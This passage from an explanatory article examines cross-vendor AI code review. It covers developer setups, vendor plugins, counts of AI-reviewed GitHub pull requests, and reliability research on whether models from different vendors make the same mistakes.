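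Lawson's set-up sends each pull request to a Claude agent, to Codex and to Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, and each ranks its findings from critical to low. The main agent must wait for all three reports before doing its own research, because Lawson noticed that the first result otherwise tends to influence it. It then investigates the findings, removes those it judges false and writes a final report. Lawson has an agent fix the bugs ranked critical or high, with his guidance, and repeats the process until none remain. If a change has too many critical bugs, he abandons it.

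He reports a false-alarm rate near zero but gives no counts. The main agent's investigation could explain much of that low rate, since it would remove false alarms even if all the reports came from one vendor's models. A pipeline that accepted only findings shared by two reviewers would discard any bug that only one of them can detect, and Tramel wanted a second vendor to catch those bugs. Lawson's method avoids some of this loss because the main agent can confirm a finding that only one reviewer made.

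Lawson values the reviews because they improve his code and his understanding of it, and he does not claim to work faster. He is happy to wait twenty minutes for a good review, and he stops to fix the older, unrelated bugs that the reviewers often find. His reasoning is almost the opposite of the argument from volume, which is that automated review keeps the queue moving. In the comments, a reader named Graham Wheeler described a tool his team had built in which the reviewers play different roles, such as architect and test engineer, instead of running on different models. He said it also worked well but was slow and expensive to run.

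### Two subscriptions and a short hand-off

Some developers already had both Claude Code and Codex. In *Introducing Claude Plugin for Codex* (2026), a member of OpenAI's developer forum writes that he had been using the Codex plugin inside Claude Code, missed having the same thing in Codex, and built the reverse plugin. He advises, "when you have both - use both!" For developers who already pay for both services, another review uses some of an allowance they have already paid for. His post does not show how many developers do, but this matters less because OpenAI lets people use its plugin with a free ChatGPT account.

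Command-line agents also made the tools easy to connect. One program can start another in a terminal, pass it text and read the answer, which is much harder when the second tool has a graphical interface built for a person to click. Codex can also run as a server under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call outside tools. Tramel added one short entry to a settings file and restarted Claude Code, and Claude could then start a Codex session the same way it searched his notes. He writes that without the standard he would have needed scripts, files passed back and forth, and custom code to connect them.

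OpenAI's plugin removed even that little work because it uses the developer's existing Codex set-up. A developer could try a cross-vendor review without moving a project or changing tools, and could stop just as easily.

### What the vendors gain

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, offered Claude Code users a second pass from a different agent. OpenAI had a commercial reason to do so. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code* calls the plugin a Trojan horse and says Claude Code dominated the market at the time. Every review through the plugin runs on OpenAI's computers and adds to its usage. Developers also get used to Codex without switching, and they encounter each new OpenAI model in their normal work.

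GitHub's position is different because Copilot offers models from several vendors. Using a second vendor's model to review code gives customers a reason to value that choice. Anthropic and OpenAI would find it awkward to build this feature into their own harnesses, since each would have to send customers' code to a competitor.

Companies had a commercial motive to promote cross-vendor review, which explains why they did so before there was much independent evidence for it. Their announcements are therefore weak evidence that it works, though the argument about blind spots could still be right.

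### From home-made connections to packaged features

Cross-vendor review spread first through bots on pull requests and then through connections that developers built themselves. The large vendors built it into their products in the spring of 2026. GitHub announced Rubber Duck one week after OpenAI released its plugin, according to the date in *GitHub Copilot CLI adds Rubber Duck review agent* (Krill, 2026).

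| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Only 57 public pull requests on GitHub have one identifiable AI product as writer and another as reviewer |
| July–September 2025 | The number reaches 25,492 |
| February 2026 | Tramel describes connecting Codex to Claude Code |
| 24 March 2026 | Anthropic publishes Rajasekaran's account, with Claude as both writer and evaluator |
| 30 March 2026 | OpenAI releases its Codex plugin for Claude Code |
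| 6 April 2026 | GitHub announces Rubber Duck, in which a GPT model criticizes Claude's work |
| 7 May 2026 | GitHub adds a Claude critic for sessions that run on GPT models |
| 18 May 2026 | A forum member announces a plugin for Claude reviews inside Codex |
| May 2026 | Lawson describes his review by Claude, Codex and Bugbot |
| 2 June 2026 | GitHub makes Rubber Duck generally available in Copilot CLI |

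The new tools attracted attention quickly. OpenAI's plugin had more than 3,700 stars on GitHub when The Decoder covered its launch, and Star History, which tracks stars, showed 34,600 on 28 October 2026. A star, like a public bookmark, shows that a GitHub user found the project interesting, but that user may never have installed it.

### How many pull requests get such a review?

The largest count comes from Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, who searched records of public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Their main difficulty was identifying which AI product, if any, had written or reviewed a pull request, because many agents work through a person's own account.

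Selvanayagam and Ghaleb used signatures to attribute pull requests to agents. Some agents leave identifiable text, such as the line with which Claude Code names Claude as co-author. Others post from an account that only the vendor controls. Many also use recognisable names for branches, the separate copies of a project in which developers prepare changes. Because anyone can choose such a name, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not accept a branch name alone as proof. Their stricter rules excluded 1.73 million of 4.56 million candidates, leaving 2,830,284 pull requests.

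They then looked for reviews with an AI signature and found at least one on 248,641 of these pull requests, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them. A different product reviewed 45,269, or 1.6% of all the agent-written pull requests. These groups overlap because 4,773 pull requests had both kinds of review.

Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the number of pull requests reviewed by another product rose from 57 to 25,492, and the number reviewed by the same product rose from 40 to 57,080. Cross-product reviews appeared on about three in ten AI-reviewed pull requests in the third quarter, but on fewer than two in ten over the whole period. Same-product review therefore probably grew faster than cross-product review after September, although the records for the last part of 2025 are incomplete.

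The average combines products that differ widely. The table below shows, for each product that wrote code, how many of its pull requests it reviewed itself and how many another product reviewed.

| Writer | Same product reviewed | Another product reviewed | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
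| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 535 | 48 | 91.8% |
| Google Jules | 0 | 478 | 0.0% |

Copilot wrote most of the pull requests in the same-product column. Excluding all of Copilot's pull requests leaves 41,703 with a same-product review and 37,754 with a cross-product one, which is close to an even split. GitHub owns both Copilot and the site where the reviews take place, so the convenience of a built-in reviewer may explain more of the overall pattern than any opinion about blind spots. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also suggest that the patterns may reflect how the products are designed.

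Claude Code's 0.5% may not reflect a strong preference for outside reviewers. The study recognises Claude Code by text in the pull request or comment, so it misses reviews that developers run with Claude and post under their own names without that text. Claude Code also accounts for only 2,052 of the AI-reviewed pull requests, a small number for such a widely used tool.

### Why product counts do not measure cross-vendor review

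The 1.6% could overstate cross-vendor review because it is based on products, and products from different vendors can run models from the same one. The most common pair by far is Codex as writer and Copilot as reviewer, which accounts for 18,114 of the 47,259 combinations of pull request and outside reviewer. Copilot can run OpenAI models, and when it does, an OpenAI model both writes and reviews the change. CodeRabbit, a specialist review bot, appears in thousands of other combinations, and its name doesn't identify a model either.

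The vendors are much clearer for a few pairs, because Codex normally runs OpenAI's models, Claude Code runs Anthropic's and Gemini Code Assist runs Google's. Gemini reviewed 8,995 pull requests by Codex and 501 by Claude Code. These reviews make up about a fifth of the cross-product pairs and correspond to roughly 0.3% of the agent-written pull requests. The true number of cross-vendor reviews in the data is probably higher, because some of the Copilot and CodeRabbit reviews must have used another vendor's model.

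The same problem affects the 208,145 same-product reviews. Some may be cross-vendor, because when Copilot combines two vendors' models, the data would show Copilot reviewing its own work.

Reviews that run in a terminal leave no public trace. When Tramel had Codex inspect his search program, the findings went straight back to Claude on his own computer. OpenAI's plugin and Rubber Duck work the same way, and developers who use them usually open a pull request after the review, if they open one at all. The study also ends on 15 April 2026, sixteen days after OpenAI released the plugin and nine days after GitHub announced Rubber Duck, so its data would have captured very little of their use even if they did leave signatures.

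The data also exclude private code, which companies may review quite differently. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviews covered about 84% of pull requests by the end of the study, compared with 8.8% of agent-written pull requests on public GitHub. The figures come from different methods and partly different periods, but the gap is large enough that public projects may not represent commercial practice.

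Even within public GitHub, the counts are lower bounds. Vendors can change or remove their signatures, and some ways of merging a pull request delete the text that identifies the writer. The percentages are harder to interpret because missing signatures affect both the number of AI-written pull requests and the number with a review, so better attribution could raise or lower the 1.6% figure.

### Is it a default?

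Recommendations for cross-vendor review are easy to find. UT Austin teaches it in its slides, Tramel and Lawson describe it with approval, and developers share instruction files that set it up. Xiang and colleagues see Claude paired with OpenAI's models more often than any other combination, but they compared the pairings with each other, not with review by a single model. People who write publicly about their coding tools are also more likely than most to have tried an unusual setup.

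Products generally don't turn on cross-vendor review by default. With OpenAI's plugin, developers have to request each review or turn on the review gate, and Copilot CLI's ordinary code review uses the session's own model. Rubber Duck comes closest to a default, since GitHub describes it as a built-in critic that the main agent can consult while it works. But when GitHub added the Claude critic in May, developers had to turn on experimental features to use it.

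The public evidence suggests that cross-vendor review is not majority practice. Even if all 45,269 cross-product reviews involved two vendors, reviews missing from the study's data would have to cover more than 48% of the agent-written pull requests for cross-vendor review to reach half. Terminal reviews may well be common among people who pay for two coding agents, but there is little reason to think they covered that large a share across public GitHub by April 2026. Where the records do show an AI reviewer, same-product review is more than four times as common as cross-product review.

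## What would independence between two models mean, and what is it worth?

A second vendor's model justifies its cost by catching bugs that another session of the model that wrote the code would miss. How many it catches depends on how good it is and how often it fails on the same code as the writing model.

### The chance that a bug escapes

A bug escapes when the writer makes it and the reviewer misses it:

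P(bug escapes) = P(writer makes it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the writer made it)

This holds for any two models. The reviewer's general miss rate is easier to find, but it can replace the second factor only if the two errors are independent. Independence means that knowing the writer made a bug gives no information about whether the reviewer will miss it.

Suppose the writer leaves a bug in 20 of every 100 changes, and the reviewer misses 25% of the bugs in a benchmark. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 5 faulty changes getting through. But if the reviewer misses 60% of the bugs this writer makes, 12 get through, and no one could have predicted that from the two rates alone.

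The higher figure is plausible because the bugs that reach a reviewer arose where the task was difficult for the writer and survived the writer's own checks and tests, so they aren't a random sample.

A second invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 bugs, 50 are easy for a model to find and 50 are hard. The model misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, so it misses half overall. Multiplying 50% by 50% predicts that 25 bugs will get past two sessions of the model. On average, 41 do, which is 1% of the easy bugs plus 81% of the hard ones. The first session catches nearly all the easy bugs, so 45 of the 50 it misses are hard, and the second session misses 82% of those 50. The same arithmetic applies if the first session is the writing agent's check of its own work.

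Now suppose the second session uses another vendor's model, with the same miss rates but a different set of hard bugs. Only 30 of its 50 hard bugs are also hard for the first model. On average, 28.2 bugs are missed by both models: 24.3 of the 30 that are hard for both, 3.6 of the 40 that are hard for only one, and 0.3 of the 30 that are easy for both.

| Second session | Hard bugs in common | Bugs that both sessions miss | Second session's miss rate on what the first left |
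|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| Other vendor, as above | 30 | 28.2 | 56.4% |
| Other vendor, independent errors | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Other vendor, opposite strengths | 0 | 9 | 18% |

Each bug that is hard for both models adds 0.64 to the number that escape. When 25 bugs are hard for both, a bug that is hard for the first model is no more likely than any other to be hard for the second, so the errors are independent. Even fewer bugs could in principle escape if each model were strong where the other is weak.

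In this example, changing vendors catches 12.8 more bugs in every 100. A team using only the first model would need six sessions to catch more than one session from each vendor would.

### Hard problems make errors coincide

Reliability researchers faced the same problem decades ago with human programmers. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification without contacting each other. The versions run side by side, and a vote picks the output. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

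Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation is usually too optimistic. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

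The first term is the product of the two separate failure rates, and the variance is the error from assuming independence. In the example with two sessions of one model, the difficulty is 0.1 for half the bugs and 0.9 for the other half, so the variance is 0.16 and the total is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

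This can happen even if the programmers never talked to each other or learned from the same teacher. Eckhardt and Lee compare them to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

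Small variations in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions needed to meet a strict reliability target. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where a version fails on average twice in 10,000 runs and 99% of the inputs never cause any version to fail. Getting the voting system's failure rate below one in a billion takes five versions according to the independence formula, but seventeen when the uneven difficulty is taken into account.

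They also found that adding versions can make a vote worse if more than half of the versions fail on the same inputs. A review panel that accepts only findings reported by a majority has the same weakness when most of its members miss a bug.

Language models seem to fit this account. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) ran the same 20 prompts on eight language-model classifiers, 100 times each. On 19 of the 20 prompts, the eight classifiers' answers were independent of each other, and one exception is no more than chance would produce. Across prompts, their answers were correlated because some prompts were difficult for all of them.

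### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same Pascal program. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version.

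Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. According to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent versions with the same failure rates would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The observed count is about 100 standard deviations higher.

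About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so working at separate universities had not prevented students from making the same mistakes. Models from two vendors can likewise make the same mistakes if the same parts of a task are difficult for both models.

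Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the study measured a casual classroom exercise rather than proper N-version development, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, with six versions of a flight-control program, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

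In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults cannot show independence, because a vote compares outputs and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They said the UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test for independence. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that it left less room for diversity than their own.

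Their strongest point was that the result had been replicated. For *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led team that included Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same type of data from 20 programs written at four universities and, according to the reply, reached the same conclusion. The critics may have been right that a stricter process would reduce shared faults, but they had no data to show it. The original result stands, though only for small programs written mostly by students.

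In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and a vote among three failed about 4 times in 100,000, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. Their failure counts imply that independent versions would have failed together only about once in a million. The vote was therefore much less reliable than a developer who expected independence would have predicted, but still much more reliable than a typical single version. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy is useless.

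Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of the students. They used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of all trios never failed. Shared errors again reduced the benefit of voting but did not eliminate it.

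### When two methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee's formula covers programmers from one population, or repeated sessions of one model. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty for each input. A covariance then takes the place of the variance:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of the two difficulties

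The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the pair does better than independent methods would. In the invented example, it is +0.032 when 30 bugs are hard for both vendors' models and −0.16 when none are.

Reviewing differs from writing a program version because the reviewer only has to notice faults in a program that already exists. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that both formulas also apply to fault detection if difficulty is defined as the probability of missing a given fault. They illustrated this with an experiment in which students looked for planted faults in simulated railway-signalling programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by testing it.

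| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reader and one tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On Program 2, the mixed pair missed fewer faults than independence would predict. 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed, while readers missed other faults more often than testers did. On Program 1, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still missed fewer faults than a pair of readers or a pair of testers. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages mean little.

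Switching vendors shouldn't be expected to add as much independence as combining reading with testing. Two models that both read a diff are doing the same thing, while testing is a different activity. A reviewer that runs the code may therefore differ more from one that only reads it than Claude differs from GPT.

More encouragingly for cross-vendor review, Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two sessions of model A leave as many bugs as two sessions of model B, one session of each never leaves more. It leaves fewer unless each bug is as hard for A to find as it is for B. This holds even when the covariance is large and positive. Mixing models of equal strength is therefore the safe choice, but whether the gain is large enough to notice is an open question.

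The guarantee no longer holds when one model is weaker. Suppose the second vendor's model in the invented example misses half of its easy bugs and all of its hard ones, or 75% overall. The mixed pair then misses 39.5 bugs, barely fewer than the 41 missed by two sessions of the first model. If the second model were weaker still, the mixed pair would miss more bugs than those two sessions, however different the models' blind spots were.

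*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) expresses the overlap between two reviewers as a correlation, where 0 means they are independent. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.64 between two sessions of one model and 0.13 between models from the two vendors. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth no more than two independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges was worth about two independent votes.

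Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient, though convenient, could capture errors whose likelihood changes from input to input. The railway data support their doubt, since readers missed 70% of the faults that involved a train's route over particular track sections and testers missed 29%, while for the other faults readers missed 33% and testers 55%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends a separate measurement for each class of fault, using known flaws that include some the writer made. A reviewer could be independent of the writer on memory errors and still tend to miss the writer's access-rights errors. The measurements also stop being valid when either model changes, which can happen every few months for coding agents.

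Very rare failures cannot be measured. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak.

### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent of the writer in ways other than coming from a different vendor. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song distinguishes four kinds of independence.

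| Kind | What it requires | How a cross-vendor pipeline can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the code | The developer pastes in the writer's transcript |
| Temporal | The reviewer works in a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds | A review loop passes on the previous findings |
| Structural | The reviewer is not subordinate to the writer | The writing agent starts the reviewer as its own subagent |
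| Model | The reviewer is a different model, usually from another company | A product's settings select the writer's model |

Changing vendors provides only model independence. A team can get the other three kinds with a single vendor's model, without paying for another subscription. Song also warns that using a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors, and the combined findings in Song's own experiment fell short of what independent reviewers would have found.

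Song adds information restriction, a modifier that can accompany any of the four. A restricted reviewer receives the code without the request or the requirements, so a badly worded request cannot mislead it, but it also cannot check whether the code does what was requested.

Song's scheme treats each kind of independence as present or absent, whereas Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3, partly by what the two systems share. Models from different vendors may still use the same tools. If both search the project with a program that skips certain folders, both can overlook the same file. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the evidence, which Song's scheme leaves out. A reviewer can meet all four of Song's conditions and still rely on the writing agent's statement that all tests passed.

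### Inputs that both models share

Two models usually work from the same request, repository and tests even when different vendors trained them, and an error in any of these can mislead both. If a developer asks for cached results to expire after 24 hours but needs them to expire at midnight, the model writing the code builds the wrong thing and the model reviewing it confirms that it matches the request. If a comment in the repository wrongly describes user numbers as unique across all customers, the first model could leave the customer out of the cache key and the second could accept the omission.

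Removing the request does not solve the problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer without an external specification can only check the code against itself. The paper makes this argument about models from one family, but a second vendor's model would lack the specification too.

Shared tests catch many bugs before the review begins, but the bugs that survive are the ones the tests don't cover, which may be harder for any reviewer to see. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the equivalent trade-off for redundant programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. A wrong test does more direct harm, since both models may treat passing it as proof that the code is correct.

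It is uncertain how much of the overlap comes from shared inputs. Knight and Leveson rewrote a specification from the Research Triangle Institute, where an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. They saw no ambiguity behind the common faults. Ron and colleagues gave the same document to their agents and traced most of the errors to parts that were ambiguous or especially hard. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect the shared specification of causing common faults, but its author knows of no published study that has tested this.

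In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a shared source of error limits how much adding reviewers can help. Suppose that 10 of 100 bugs come from a mistaken request and no reviewer can detect them from the material it receives, while each reviewer independently misses half of the other 90. On average, two reviewers together miss 32.5 bugs and four miss 15.6. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the total below 10, and neither can changing the vendor, because every model receives the same mistaken request. Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation treats the other 90 bugs as equally difficult.

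## Do models from different vendors make the same mistakes?

When developers say that a model has blind spots, they may mean that every session of it fails on the same code, or that it reviews its own code too leniently. These problems need different fixes. Suppose Claude leaves the customer ID out of a cache key because it assumes user IDs are unique across all customers. A new Claude session may well make the same assumption and miss the bug, and hiding who wrote the code won't help. But if Claude can recognise the error and overlooks it only because it wrote the code, a new session may be enough to catch it, without a second vendor's model.

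### Matching wrong answers

The largest comparisons of models' errors use multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it counts how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both answered wrongly.

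| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, average pair | If models picked wrong options at random | Increase when one company developed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 2.2 percentage points |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 6.6 percentage points |

The last column comes from a regression that controls for the models' accuracy. Sharing a developer has a real but small effect compared with the overlap between models from different companies. Accuracy matters more on Helm. For two models from different companies, the regression predicts a match rate of about 60% if both have average accuracy and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above it.

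These figures are limited evidence about code review. The same-company pairs are different models, such as two sizes of Llama. Kim and colleagues did not measure two sessions of the same model, which is the cheap alternative to a second vendor. The random baseline also assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers try to make some of them tempting. Errors in the answer key would push the match up further, because two models that both answer correctly would count as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors, which could explain part of the link with accuracy.

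Accurate models can have a high match rate, meaning they often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, without causing review to miss more errors. Two models that are both wrong on 5 questions in 100 and give the same wrong answer on 4 of them have a higher match rate (80%) than two that are both wrong on 20 and give the same wrong answer on 10 (50%), but they share fewer mistakes.

Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company, instead of an answer key, to grade other models. Each grader overstated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Likewise, a model reviewing code is likely to approve a bug that it would have written itself.

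### Similarity beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors grow more alike as models improve. They used a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

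Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if each made its mistakes at random. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than they would by chance, and the maximum is 1. The measure is probabilistic because it uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its first choice. A model split 51 to 49 between two options therefore counts as close to one split 49 to 51.

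Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two results are not fully independent. Both papers also predate the models that developers now use for review.

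In another experiment, nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. This bias can arise without favouritism because a judge may accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so hiding the author's name wouldn't remove it.

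Newer work in other fields also finds that models from different vendors often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical of human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. In code review, a test can often identify a correct answer that a vote would miss.

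### Hard questions or similar models?

Some of this overlap is the kind that Eckhardt and Lee described, in which models fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It models the chance that model j answers question i correctly as

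P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted these values separately for each answer option, so the method also accounts for tempting wrong options. Most of the correlation between models then disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

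But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models did not appear correlated, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The method would also mistake a weakness shared by every model in the data for question difficulty, and Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is correct. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose only slightly on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

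What a team should do about a missed bug depends on which explanation is right. If a problem is hard for every current model, changing vendors won't help much. If OpenAI's models resemble one another more than they resemble other companies' models, as the second analysis suggests, changing vendors should help somewhat.

### Shared faults in generated code

Shared test failures in programs are more relevant to code review than shared errors on exam questions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about thirty tests per problem, including edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

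The researchers compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If a problem has ten tests and the programs fail four and five of them, chance predicts 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 shared failures. The score is the excess over chance in standard deviations, so zero would mean independence. If the second program fails all four tests that the first one fails, the score is about 2.4. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. This baseline treats the tests within each group as equally hard, so the score includes some of the difficulty effect that Jo and colleagues tried to remove.

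Two programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher for overlap than two from different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Using different models therefore reduced the overlap, especially on edge cases, but most of it remained.

Nogueira and colleagues also simulated majority votes and calculated how much of the improvement available under independence each vote achieved.

| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
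|---|---|---|
| Three | 27% | 44% |
| Five | 24% | 44% |

In the votes among three programs, each of the twelve models did better when combined with other models than with more copies of itself. This is good evidence for the first claim about blind spots, because the exam studies lack this comparison. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of using different vendors, since the twelve included two models from Anthropic and several from Google and OpenAI. The pair with the least overlap, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, did come from different vendors. They had an average score of 0.80, and votes among three of their programs achieved 59% of the available improvement.

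No combination beat the strongest model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% reliability alone. The best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. Voting is harder for a mixed group than review, because a vote needs most members to be right, whereas a reviewer can help by noticing one fault the writer missed.

Unlike Kim and Goel and their colleagues, Nogueira's team found that stronger models failed in less similar ways. Weak models often shared simple errors that strong ones avoided. On one problem, for example, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. The exam studies measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer, while this study measured whether their programs failed the same tests, so both findings could be true. Faulty answer keys in the exam studies could also explain some of the difference, since Nogueira's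 team checked its tests against several human-written solutions. The team's result is more relevant to code, but it did not test the largest frontier models.

The researchers then read about 650 of the faulty programs. One problem was to work out from the positions of values on a grid whether they connected. Thirty-four programs failed on it in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was to rely on overall quantities such as the grid's size instead of the positions. A reviewer inclined to take the same shortcut could accept every version.

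Ron and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. Of their 48 accepted programs, 21 failed at least once. Pairing these 21 programs gave 52 pairs from the same harness, and 65% of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The other 158 pairs came from different harnesses, which usually meant different vendors. They failed identically less often, but 55% still did. The overlap in failures was no greater than chance in 32% of the different-harness pairs, compared with 12% of the same-harness pairs.

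The most common shared fault was geometric. Two of the task's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so the program can wrongly report that they don't fit. Programs from several agents had this fault, including one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed at all, so a GPT model might have caught the fault in Claude's code, although Ron and colleagues did not test code review.

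Studies that classify bugs are more encouraging. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026) examined 86,726 programs that crashed or would not compile, written by seven models, and found that the types of error varied strongly by model. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) likewise reports that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce different types of bug. But two models can differ in their most common bugs and still fail on the same difficult function. A model that rarely makes a certain type of mistake also won't necessarily notice it when reviewing someone else's code.

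### Why errors coincide

Researchers know more about how often models fail together than about why. Of the proposed causes, difficult requirements have the most direct support. Nogueira's team measured more overlap on edge cases, and Ron's team traced repeated failures to particular parts of the specification.

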